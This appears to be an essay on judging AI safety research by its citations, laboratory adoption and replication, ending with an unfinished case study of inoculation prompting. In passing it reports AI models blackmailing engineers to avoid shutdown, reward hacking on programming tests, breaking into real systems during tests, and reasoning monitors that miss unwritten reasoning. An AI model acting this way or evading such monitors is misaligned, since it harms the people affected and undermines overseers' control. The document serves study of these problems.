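# Citations and Later Use as Evidence of the Value of AI Safety Research

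## What later use could show about a research result

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It ranges from experiments on existing models to arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Funders have to judge this work when they decide which groups to support, and AI companies have to judge it when they choose methods for their safety testing. In some sciences, people can eventually check a result against ground truth, an independent and accepted answer. Much AI safety research has no such answer, so people often judge a result by what others later do with it.

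Results in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, are hard to check because the right answer is often unknown. Suppose a team reports that a certain group of internal units makes a language model flatter its users. Checking that claim requires knowing what actually drives the model's behaviour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that drive a model's prediction from those that produce the outcome in the world. An explanation of the model has to match the features that drive its prediction, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. This is hard to establish with real-world data, so the paper uses artificial settings. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses models that follow a known decision tree, so it also has an exact answer key. Commercial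 language models have none, because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Researchers can instead compare a new explanation with an earlier one by human analysts, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) finds that this rewards automated systems for memorising old analyses, and that the human explanations can be subjective or incomplete.

Conceptual work is even harder to evaluate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they check whether a number went up. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could do this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* for ten failures of AI models, including deception and sycophancy, because public benchmarks already measure them. In ordinary empirical science and mathematics, evaluators rely on experiments and proofs. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual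 research, they can only think about the work and argue over it. A forecast about advanced AI may well have a true answer, but people have to act on the forecast before they know that answer.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, therefore studies proxies such as honesty tests, and someone must judge how much a proxy reveals about the system itself. The researchers accept that, as a result, most alignment research at a given moment could be correct or most of it incorrect, and the field might be unable to tell which.

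### Uptake, reception and replication

Uptake is any later use of a research result by others, and it takes three forms. Citation is a reference to the result in a later publication. Adoption is use of a method or finding in the working practice of an AI laboratory, an evaluator or a standards body. For example, Anthropic used steering, a technique that alters a model's internal activity, when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses this case. Extension is new research that builds on the result. Carlsmith notes that hypotheses from once purely theoretical discussions of deceptive AI have become testable as models improved. Experiments that test them extend the older arguments. A result can have one form of uptake without the others, as when an engineer uses a method every day for years but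 never writes a paper that cites it.

Later use differs from reception at publication, which consists of referees' reports, acceptance or rejection, and, on internet forums, readers' votes. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025), an essay on the Alignment Forum, received a score of 77 and three comments within its first months. Later use should provide more information than such reception, mainly because people who spend weeks building on a result have a chance to find out that it does not work, while a vote takes a second and records what a reader thought of the text.

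Referees' judgments and later citations are not independent, though. *Science of science* (Traag, 2025), a review of research on citations, discusses a study of the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie* which found that referees' decisions predicted how often the accepted and rejected papers were later cited. But publication in a prestigious journal itself attracts citations, so the referees may have caused part of the difference they seemed to foresee.

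Replication, an independent attempt to obtain the same result, tests correctness more directly than citation or later use does, because it can show that a finding fails, whereas people who cite a finding usually take it as given. Replication would be the better guide if it were more common. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial test of its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person did all the coding. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to about 28%. Even at the top of that range, most papers would cite no outside check that a reader could look up.

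### Four senses of value

Value here means how much a result helps make AI safer. People who study research evaluation treat quality as having several dimensions. In *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) list soundness, originality, scientific value and societal value. They argue that citations reflect something of a work's scientific impact and relevance, but that there is no evidence they reflect the other dimensions. Academics also seem to doubt that citations capture quality. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that when groups of academics define research quality, they tend to leave citations out and settle on rigour, originality and significance.

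In the plainest sense, a safety result is valuable if it is correct. Suppose an unknown student publishes a short paper in the week of a major model release. The paper correctly shows that a popular test for deception in language models also reacts to ordinary sarcasm, but nobody ever cites it or changes the test.

Whether a result is useful is a separate question from whether it is true, since a true finding can help no one and a crude theory can yield a good tool. A popular result may be neither true nor useful. For example, software might colour each word of a prompt by how much it supposedly influenced the model's answer. The colours might look sensible and appear in hundreds of papers, yet bear no relation to what the model computed and help nobody predict what it will do. Something similar happened on a larger scale in physics. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists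 widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without evidence for it. They gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

A result can also be correct and useful even though its authors made little difference. Its counterfactual value is the difference it made compared with what would have happened if its authors had not produced it. Suppose a group publishes a way to catch models cheating on programming tests, and every large laboratory uses it for the next three years. If two other groups had the same method in draft and would have published it two months later, the first group added only two months of use. That matters to a funder who wants to know what the money bought, but it hardly matters to an engineer looking for a method that works.

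Another kind of value is how much a result reduces risk, and this can be negative. Suppose a screening test reliably catches clumsy misbehaviour in AI models but misses careful misbehaviour. The test works as claimed and saves evaluators time. Laboratories everywhere adopt it, and when models pass, they release some that they would otherwise have held back for longer study. Each additional user then adds to the risk, yet judged by its number of users, the test would rank among the field's great successes.

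### What high or low uptake implies

None of these cases shows that uptake is worthless as evidence. They show that it can mislead, as most evidence can. How much it should move a judgment depends on how much more often valuable results attract uptake than other results do. Write $V$ for "the result is valuable", in whichever sense the judge has chosen, and $U$ for "the result had high uptake", by some threshold fixed in advance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

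$$P(V \mid U) = \frac{P(U \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(U \mid V)\,P(V) + P(U \mid \text{not } V)\,P(\text{not } V)}.$$

Suppose that 20% of results are valuable, and that 40% of valuable results and 10% of the others reach high uptake. These numbers are hypothetical. Out of 1,000 results, 200 are valuable, and 80 of those reach high uptake. Of the remaining 800, 80 also reach high uptake. Half of the 160 results with high uptake are therefore valuable, so learning that a result had high uptake raises the probability that it is valuable from 20% to 50%.

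Low uptake changes the judgment much less. Of the 840 results with low uptake, 120 are valuable, or about 14%, so a judge who began at 20% has learned rather little. Filtering out results with low uptake would also discard 120 of the 200 valuable results.

How much an observation should change the estimate of a result's value depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the result is valuable than if it is not. High uptake here has a ratio of 40% to 10%, or 4, and low uptake has a ratio of 60% to 90%, or two thirds. A ratio of 1 would provide no information, and both ratios move towards 1 if worthless results catch on more easily. The table keeps the 20% starting point and the 40% rate for valuable results fixed and changes only the rate for the others.

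| High uptake among other results | Likelihood ratio of high uptake | Probability of value after high uptake | Probability of value after low uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 50% | 14% |
| 20% | 2 | 33% | 16% |
| 30% | 1.3 | 25% | 18% |
| 40% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, people take up valuable and worthless results equally often, so the judge learns nothing about a result's value from its uptake. If people took up worthless results more often, for example because flashy errors spread faster than correct but dull findings, high uptake would be evidence against a result's value.

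The chance that a result is valuable also depends on the starting probability. With the original ratio of 4, someone who thinks only 5% of results are valuable would put the chance at about 17% after seeing high uptake. A lack of high uptake can also be strong evidence. If 90% of valuable results attracted high uptake, compared with 22.5% of the others, the ratio for high uptake would still be 4, but at the original starting probability a result without it would have only about a 3% chance of being valuable. Whether a lack of high uptake is evidence against a result therefore depends on whether the field reliably notices good work.

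Citations, adoption by a laboratory and follow-up papers may not be independent signs of a result's value, so adding them up can overstate the evidence. If citation and adoption were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, the two together would raise the judge's estimate from 20% to 80%. If laboratories simply adopt whatever people cite most, adoption adds nothing, and the estimate stays at the 50% that citation alone supports. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same problem about safety assessments, where several pieces of evidence can rest on one shared assumption and a reader who treats them as separate becomes overconfident.

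Finding out how often valuable results actually attract high uptake requires a collection of results whose value is already known, but evaluators look at uptake because they lack that knowledge. Traag says the fundamental problem of research evaluation is that quality is unobservable. Expert opinion only partly solves this problem, since referees of the same paper tend to agree poorly with one another. Researchers who want to know whether referees judge well often compare their verdicts with citation counts because, according to *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014), they lack other workable indicators. Agreement between the two could mean that both follow quality or that both follow reputation. Fields in which replication or experiment eventually settled which results were valuable offer some outside evidence on the rates, but applying those rates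 to AI safety requires a further assumption.

### Delay, and a field without settled standards

Uptake is a lagging indicator, meaning that it changes only after the thing it measures has happened. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, counts citations over the three years after publication, so its counts for recent papers are incomplete. A paper from 2025 has no complete count until 2028. Soon after publication, a lack of uptake is very weak evidence that a result isn't valuable. If 2% of valuable results and 1% of the others have reached high uptake after one month, then not having reached it lowers a result's chance of being valuable only from 20% to 19.8%. Uptake can also take far longer than any citation count allows for. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In*, an essay on interpretability, that microscopes seem to have languished for around fifty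 years before Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* showed people what they were for.

In most of science, discovering an error late is an inconvenience, because later work exposes errors that earlier work missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this. An over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake, and a drop in citations or use after deployment would come too late to inform that decision.

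AI safety may also be preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field whose members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability, where researchers agreed neither on what to study nor on how to evaluate a result. Metrics alone do not settle these disagreements, because a young field does not yet know which summary statistics to trust, as a 2024 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on interpretability, observes. Google DeepMind's team wrote in a summary of its change of course that "it is easy to do research that doesn't make real progress." The team had spent much of 2024 on one technique and improved its scores for approximation error, but it was unclear what a lower but still imperfect score implied.

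Sharkey disputes the label "preparadigmatic". He argues that interpretability has a paradigm, though a disappointing one, because it inherited its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with networks. He grants that the field could fairly be called preparadigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. When judging a result by its uptake, the label matters less than whether users have a good way to tell that the result works. If they do, their choices reflect what they found out, and the likelihood ratio can be well above 1. Otherwise, even a thousand users may all have made the same guess, so their number may add little evidence that the result works.

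## Citations: what they record and what they miss

Citation is the easiest form of uptake to count, because academic papers list the works they cite and databases total these references. Every citation counts the same, although an author may cite one paper because the whole project depends on it and another because a referee asked for it. A citation count is therefore good evidence of later use only to the extent that authors use the papers they cite.

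### Why authors cite

Eugene Garfield, who proposed the journal impact factor, listed fifteen reasons for citing a paper, according to *Incidental or influential?* (2017). An author may use the paper's method, need the paper as background, compare results with it or think it is wrong. Some citations are a courtesy to a colleague, and some only satisfy a journal or a referee.

In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) review 41 studies of citing and describe two theories of why scientists cite. The sociologist Robert Merton held that they do it mainly to give their peers credit, which would make a citation count a rough tally of intellectual debts. Social constructivists hold that scientists cite to persuade, since a reference to a respected paper makes a claim harder to attack. On this view, a paper can collect citations because it is convenient to point to, whether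 or not anybody has checked it. The studies in the review found both kinds of reason.

To separate these cases, researchers read the text around each citation and label its function. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used trained annotators to label 1,969 citations this way in papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The annotators also marked whether each citation was essential to understanding the new paper's contribution or merely positioned the paper in its field. The examples in the table are invented.

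| Function | What the citing author does | Citations | Share essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Gives context, as when an introduction mentions earlier work on deceptive models | 1,021 | 0% |
| Use | Takes over data or a method, as when an evaluator runs the earlier paper's deception test | 365 | 98% |
| Comparison or contrast | Sets two pieces of work side by side, as when a new detector beats an old one | 344 | 23% |
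| Motivation | Shows why the project is needed, for example by quoting a high failure rate | 98 | 7% |
| Future work | Names an idea to try later | 68 | 0% |
| Continuation | Carries on the same authors' earlier project | 51 | 90% |
| Extension | Develops the cited data or method further | 22 | 95% |

About a quarter of all these citations were essential. Only about 1% were extensions, which would reveal the most about whether a result holds up. Continuation is more common, but it involves authors building on their own work, so it doesn't show uptake by others. The true shares of motivation, future work and continuation are probably smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers sought extra examples of these rare types. Versions of the scheme are still in use. For example, *SemanticCite* (2025), a tool for checking citations, sorts them into six similar categories.

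Labelling a whole field this way requires software, which makes many mistakes. When the classifier that Jurgens and colleagues trained marked a citation as essential, it was right about 68% of the time, and it found only 56% of the citations that people had marked as essential. The clue to how a citation is used is often outside the citing sentence. In one paper, a sentence about the image database ImageNet reads like background, and a reader can tell only from the sentence before it that the authors built their own dataset from ImageNet.

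Estimates of how often authors criticise what they cite range from a few percent to nearly a third, partly because researchers define criticism differently. Among the studies that Tahamtan and Bornmann review, Teufel and colleagues (2006) found 4.1% negative citations in computational linguistics. Wang and colleagues (2012) found about 30% in 40 engineering papers, but they searched for cue words such as "but" and "however", which authors also use for milder purposes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a language model to sort the citations in 1,746 papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2025. It classed 21% as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mere mentions. The contrasting category includes baselines, the older methods that researchers try to beat with new ones. A safety method that many researchers try to beat will therefore collect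 many contrasting citations, which are a sign that they take it seriously. Citation counts also give refutations the same weight as endorsements.

Some authors now let language models draft citing sentences, which may change what a citation records. Liu and colleagues removed each citing sentence, gave six models the surrounding text and asked for a replacement that cited real papers. Between 11% and 17% of the models' citations were contrasting, and the papers they chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen. A model's citation may therefore show only that the cited paper is famous. But the experiment may exaggerate the effect on published papers, because an author can tell a model which papers the project used and correct what it writes.

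### How many citations mark real dependence

A reader can only guess from the text whether a cited paper mattered to the project. For *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed 9,380 researchers about 17,154 references in their own papers from 2015, asking how much each reference had influenced their research choices. For 54% of the references, the researchers reported a minor or very minor influence, meaning it had shaped at most a small part of the paper, such as a sentence or two in the discussion. They had found about 42% of the references only after the early stage of design and data collection, by which time they had already made many of the main choices.

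The researchers also estimated the probability that a citation marks a major influence, such as on the choice of theory or method. It was 6.2% for a paper cited once, 15.6% for one cited 1,000 times and 20.6% for one cited 10,000 times. Even for the most famous papers, about four in five citations don't mark a major influence. But because that probability rises with a paper's citation count, raw counts understate the gap in influence between famous and obscure papers. Fame itself may explain some of the famous papers' influence, since authors discover well-known papers earlier and read them more closely.

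Stricter definitions give smaller shares. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) reports that the 2006 study of computational linguistics found that 18.9% of references supplied an essential component, such as a definition, a tool or a starting point. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, flags a citation as influential if the new paper uses or extends the cited work. Valenzuela and Etzioni, whose research underlies the flag, put 14.6% of citations in this class. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) found the flag on only 4.8% of about 17 million citations in computer science. The software has to rely on outward signs. In the version used in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018), a citation can qualify if the new paper refers to the older one at least three times, mentions it alongside experimental results or names it as a foundation.

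None of these samples comes from AI safety, and the closest field among them is language processing. If safety papers are similar, between one in twenty and one in four of the papers that cite a safety paper depend on it. For a paper with 40 citations, that would be two to ten papers. A judge would probably learn more from reading those than from knowing the total number of citations.

A result can be incorrect even if later work really depends on it. Aksnes and colleagues warn that relying more on citation indicators in funding may draw attention away from soundness and societal value, the qualities a safety funder cares about most.

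### Correcting for skew, age and field

A small share of papers receives a large share of all citations. *Making AI citations count with Asta* (Atmakuri, Singh and Downey, 2025) compared the papers that Asta, an AI research assistant, cites with those that authors cited in 2025. Among papers that both had cited at least once, the top 1% received 23.2% of the authors' citations and the top 10% received almost half. Few papers therefore have a citation count near the average. If 99 papers have 5 citations each and one has 1,505, the average is 20, which is four times what each of the 99 received.

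Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. *Methods for the generation of normalized citation impact scores in bibliometrics* (2014) reports that in the Web of Science, a large citation database, articles from 2000 had an average of 22.53 citations, while articles from 2010 had 7.34. Averages also vary by subject and type of article. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that review articles tend to attract many more citations than ordinary research articles.

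The simplest correction for age divides a paper's citations by the years since publication. This treats citations from every year alike, but early and late ones may mean different things. *Citations* (2016), an article on the "impact fallacy", argues that early citations are a kind of currency at the research front, where claims often do not last. Later citations can help turn a claim into a standard concept.

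Another approach is to count only citations within a citation window, a fixed period after publication such as two years. This gives each paper the same amount of time, but not the same number of papers that might cite it. The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 57 AI safety papers in 2020 and 2021 combined, and 1,743 in 2025 and 2026, not yet counting NeurIPS 2026. In the two years after its publication year, a safety paper from 2024 could therefore be cited by about thirty times as many new safety papers at these conferences as one from 2019.

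Field normalisation corrects for both age and subject by comparing a paper with others of the same year and field. *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators* (2013) defines the normalised citation score as

$$\text{NCS} = \frac{c}{e},$$

where $c$ is the paper's number of citations and $e$ is the average number for all papers in the same field and year. A score of 1 is average, and a score of 2 means twice as many citations as expected. Commercial databases sell close relatives of this score under other names, and *A field- and time-normalized Bayesian approach* (2024) describes versions that also compare only documents of the same type.

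Suppose that in 2026 a funder compares two safety papers. One, from 2021, is about adversarial robustness, or how well AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The other, from 2024, is about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

| | Robustness paper (2021) | Agent foundations paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by 2026 | 120 | 18 |
| Citations per year | 24 | 9 |
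| Average for the same subfield and year | 150 | 6 |
| Score within the subfield | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Average for all safety papers of that year | 100 | 30 |
| Score within AI safety | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The robustness paper has far more citations than the agent foundations paper, and it also has more per year. The order reverses when each paper is compared with others from its subfield and year, because 120 citations is slightly below average for a 2021 robustness paper and 18 is three times the average for a 2024 agent foundations paper. If the funder treats AI safety as a single field, the robustness paper ranks higher again.

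The formula doesn't determine whether it is right to compare a paper with its subfield or with a wider field. The subfield score measures how well a paper did among its closest peers, so it gives the best paper in a worthless subfield the same credit as the best paper in a vital one. The wider score allows comparison across subfields, but it favors those with many active authors and long reference lists. A funder choosing between two agent foundations groups can reasonably use the subfield score, but it hardly helps in deciding whether to fund agent foundations at all.

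Averages are also unstable in small subfields. Suppose the average of 6 comes from 20 papers with 120 citations in total, and one of the other papers gains 200 citations because a well-known company mentions it. The average rises to 16 and the score of the agent foundations paper falls from 3.0 to about 1.1, although nobody's opinion of it has changed. Bornmann, Marx and Barth (2013), in *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems*, recommend percentiles instead, which rank a paper among those of the same field and year. In the example, the agent foundations paper would drop by at most one place. Percentiles still require a list of which papers belong to which field, and AI safety has no standard list. *A systematic empirical comparison* also tests methods that avoid such lists by giving less weight to citations from journals whose papers have long reference lists,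 but forum posts and company reports don't appear in journals.

### What counts in AI safety show

These corrections matter because AI safety has grown quickly. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 on, and identified 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These figures measure how much safety work the conferences accept, not whether anyone later used it.

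Safety articles seem to attract more citations than AI articles in general. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which compiles data on research, examined about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. If an article's score is its citations divided by the average for its field, a safety article with 28 citations scores 1 when the field is safety and 1.75 when the field is AI.

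ETO defines safety very broadly and relies on a machine-learning model that sometimes includes unrelated articles. The corpus leaves out unpublished research and articles that appeared only in Chinese. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, listed algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning among the field's notable clusters. The average may therefore be of little use for judging research on topics such as deceptive AI systems. That edition covered 2017 to 2022 and reported an average of 33 citations per safety article. The new edition replaced articles from 2017 with articles from 2023, which had had little time to collect citations, so the later fall to 28 doesn't necessarily mean that safety research lost influence.

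Citations are also distributed very unevenly, which the average does not show. ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, cover 11,829 safety articles with an author at an American organisation. These articles average 48.1 citations, but the 1,643 in the most cited group average 235.3. About 14% of the articles therefore received about 68% of the citations, and the rest averaged about 18.

Much of the most cited work comes from a few companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies contributed to about a third of these papers, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Strauss and colleagues divided the citations of joint papers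 by authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received half.

Citations may be concentrated in these companies because they do better research, or because they have models and computing power that universities lack. Subject matter probably plays a part too, because the companies' lead comes mainly from alignment and testing. One of OpenAI's most cited papers, on training language models with human feedback, describes a technique that also makes a chatbot more helpful to its users. Many people who cite it are probably building products and have no particular interest in safety. Their citations record real use, but only some of it makes AI safer.

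A dataset of 521 safety contributions from 2019 to 2025, drawn from annual overviews of technical safety research, shows a similar pattern. It includes blog posts as well as papers. By August 2026, 409 of the contributions had citation counts, and the top quarter of these received at least 45.8 citations a year. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, had at least one author on 36.3% of the contributions with a known affiliation, but on 52.0% of the highly cited ones. This comparison adjusts for age but not for subfield. If laboratories tend to work on popular subjects such as evaluations, part of the difference would disappear after adjusting for subfield. The comparison also gives a laboratory full credit for any joint paper, even if only one of twenty authors works there.

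### Research that the indexes miss

A database counts a citation only if it has records of both the citing work and the cited work. Even in ordinary conference papers, some references can't be matched to a record. Liu and colleagues could link 86.7% of the human authors' references to records in the Dimensions database, and dropped the rest. AI safety depends more than most fields on forum posts, company blogs and reports that scholarly databases index poorly. If forty forum posts discuss a theorem from another forum post, a database that doesn't index the forum will show no citations.

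Ordinary citation counts leave out the citations in AI systems' answers. Atmakuri and colleagues logged almost five million of these in the answers that Asta, one such system, gave to about 113,000 questions. Their log is also incomplete, since it covers only papers in the Semantic Scholar database.

A paper missing from a citation database may still have been cited. OpenAlex, the free database from which Strauss and colleagues drew most of their data, contained no papers by Anthropic, so someone who relied on it alone might conclude that Anthropic's research had no influence. When the researchers collected papers from the company's website and looked up citations elsewhere, they credited Anthropic with 62 papers and 8,127 citations for its research on generative AI.

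Their own data lacked citation counts for 43 papers, and in a regression on which papers reach the top 1% they replaced the missing values with zeros. Those papers therefore could not reach the top group, however often they were cited. The paper on human feedback, with about 13,000 citations, also seems to be missing from the dataset, which has only an earlier version with no citation data. Adding those citations would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three quarters. Because citations are so skewed, omitting one famous paper can distort a comparison more than omitting dozens of ordinary ones.

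In the dataset of 521 contributions, the 112 without a match are treated as missing. Counting them as zeros would lower the cutoff for the top quarter, and about 28 more papers would qualify as highly cited with no new citations. Leaving them out avoids that error but not every bias. Among contributions with a known affiliation, about 30% of those from frontier laboratories and 16% of the others are highly cited. If all 112 missing contributions came from outside the laboratories, which is the extreme case, the rates among works with a citation count would be about 30% and 26%, and most of the apparent advantage would disappear. Laboratories publish blog posts too, so the bias is probably smaller than this, but measuring it would require knowing who wrote the missing items.

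Theory and agent foundations probably lose the most. They make up about 9% of the works that dataset's classifier could score (43 of 477), but agent foundations makes up only about 1% of the safety papers at the three conferences (27 of 2,328). Interpretability's share is higher at the conferences, at 28% compared with 22% in the dataset. The two collections define their categories differently, so the exact ratios mean little, but a difference as large as the one for theory suggests that much theoretical work appears outside the main conferences.

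The same problem probably affects strategy and forecasting, which has 8 conference papers, and policy work, which often appears as reports. It may also affect control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Control has 9 conference papers, but it is also a young subject, and the classifier may have put some of its papers under monitoring. Interpretability has a narrower problem, because its total is large but the database lacks papers from Anthropic, one of the subject's main producers.

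These gaps also affect which research people read. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied how alignment researchers understand human values. They began with four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations, collected 576 papers that cited them and sorted these by citation count, which they call "a weak proxy for the quality and impact of each paper". They kept 94 for close reading. An essay on human values that cites none of the four papers, or that has no record in the database, could not enter the sample, however much it had influenced the people who wrote the other papers.

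## Adoption by AI laboratories

A laboratory's adoption of a safety method should reveal more about the method's value than a citation does. A researcher can cite a paper in a few seconds, whereas a laboratory has to pay engineers to build the method, run it on expensive models and accept its effects on the product. However, companies publish far less about the methods they use than academics do about the papers they draw on, so outsiders usually have only partial evidence of adoption.

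### Degrees of adoption

Adoption ranges from one engineer briefly trying a method to a laboratory running it on every conversation with a deployed model. Each degree of adoption leaves different public evidence.

| Degree of adoption | Public trace | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Trial inside a laboratory | A paper or blog post, if staff write one | Failed trials, and why staff dropped the method |
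| Evaluation of a model before release | A description of the test and its result in a system card | How much the result influenced the decision to release |
| Training of a released model | A remark in a paper or blog post, often after the release | Which models, how much of their training, and the effect at full scale |
| Monitoring of a deployed model | A mention of the safeguard, or a report on an incident | Thresholds, false alarms and what staff do about a warning |

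System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, often describe evaluations at length. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), for example, covers reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, as well as the model's ability to sabotage work and its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) adds findings from METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models.

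A system card shows that a laboratory ran a test, but the test may be poor. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who monitor a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning the model does not write down. The models that grade the tests also mostly come from the same family as the tested model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the card's verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe.

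Use in training is harder to observe, and news of it can arrive months late. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., May 2026) later disclosed that Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with other methods. The researchers now think this kind of training probably fixes the symptom but not the underlying problem. Someone who counted uses in released models would still credit the method with two adoptions.

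The public often learns about a laboratory's monitoring when something goes wrong. During misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems that belonged to other organisations. Anthropic's assessment of these incidents (2026) found that the classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. A newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst one because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the attack was happening in a simulation. Anthropic's audits before release, which it had adopted to find such problems, had not warned of misalignment this severe.

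Companies also monitor training itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on how staff check training data and on attempts to test that monitoring by attacking it.

### What laboratories tend to adopt

Adoption is informative because a useless step in a training run wastes computing time and may make the model worse. Engineers therefore have a reason to check that a method works and to remove it if it doesn't.

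But the companies that put resources into adopting a method also decide what they want from it. A company will more readily adopt a method that is cheap, doesn't weaken the product and is already familiar to its staff. This may favour linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, over more elaborate interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders. A method that makes a model much slower could be more valuable for safety and still never be used beyond a trial.

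Familiarity matters because nobody can try every published method. Suppose a laboratory tests half of the methods that its own staff propose and 5% of those that outsiders publish, then keeps 60% of the valuable methods it tests and 15% of the others. Adoption then has a likelihood ratio of 4 for both groups, so someone who initially gave a method a 20% chance of being valuable would raise that to 50% if the laboratory adopted it. If the laboratory doesn't adopt the method, the chance falls to about 16% for an in-house method but only to 19.6% for an outside one, because the laboratory probably never tried the outside method. Outsiders should therefore not infer much from a laboratory's not adopting their work.

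This calculation assumes that the laboratory's tests measure value for safety. If they mostly measure whether customers like the result, the likelihood ratio could be much closer to 1. The ratio would also fall if researchers began seeking token uses of their methods to impress funders.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting went from publication to reported use in production in less than two months. The method addresses a problem companies often face, having to train models on flawed data. For example, a programming exercise might ask for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, but test only that the answer for 10 is 2. A function that always returns 2 will pass, and a model that trains on many such solutions learns to cheat.

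Inoculation prompting leaves the bad solutions in the training data but adds an instruction to produce them, such as a request for code that works only on the given test. Because the instruction already makes cheating likely, training does not have to change the model's default behaviour as much. When people later use the model without the instruction, it cheats less than it would have after ordinary training.

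Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in four settings in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained models on code that cheated, on restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambience always went with a high rating, on maths problems in which the user's guess was always right, and on persuasive but rude replies from Reddit. With suitable instructions, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skill. In the main coding experiment, with two of the four instructions, a model trained only on cheating solutions solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

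They also found that the wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. On the maths problems, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct made it less sycophantic after training, while telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. To choose between instructions, they suggest checking how strongly each one produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four cases, the correlation between this measure and how well the instruction later protected against the behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, the model never cheated on request before training, so the check could not rank the instructions, although some of them worked.

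Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reported the same technique in the same month, in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English and often still used capitals. They also applied the technique to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, misbehaves much more widely. Adding the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this across three datasets.

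The method has most of the features a laboratory would look for. Tan and colleagues point out that it needs no extra data, no new training objective and no access to the model's internal activity. Anthropic's staff also knew about it, since Wichers and colleagues did their work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and two of them worked at the company.

#### Anthropic's use of the method

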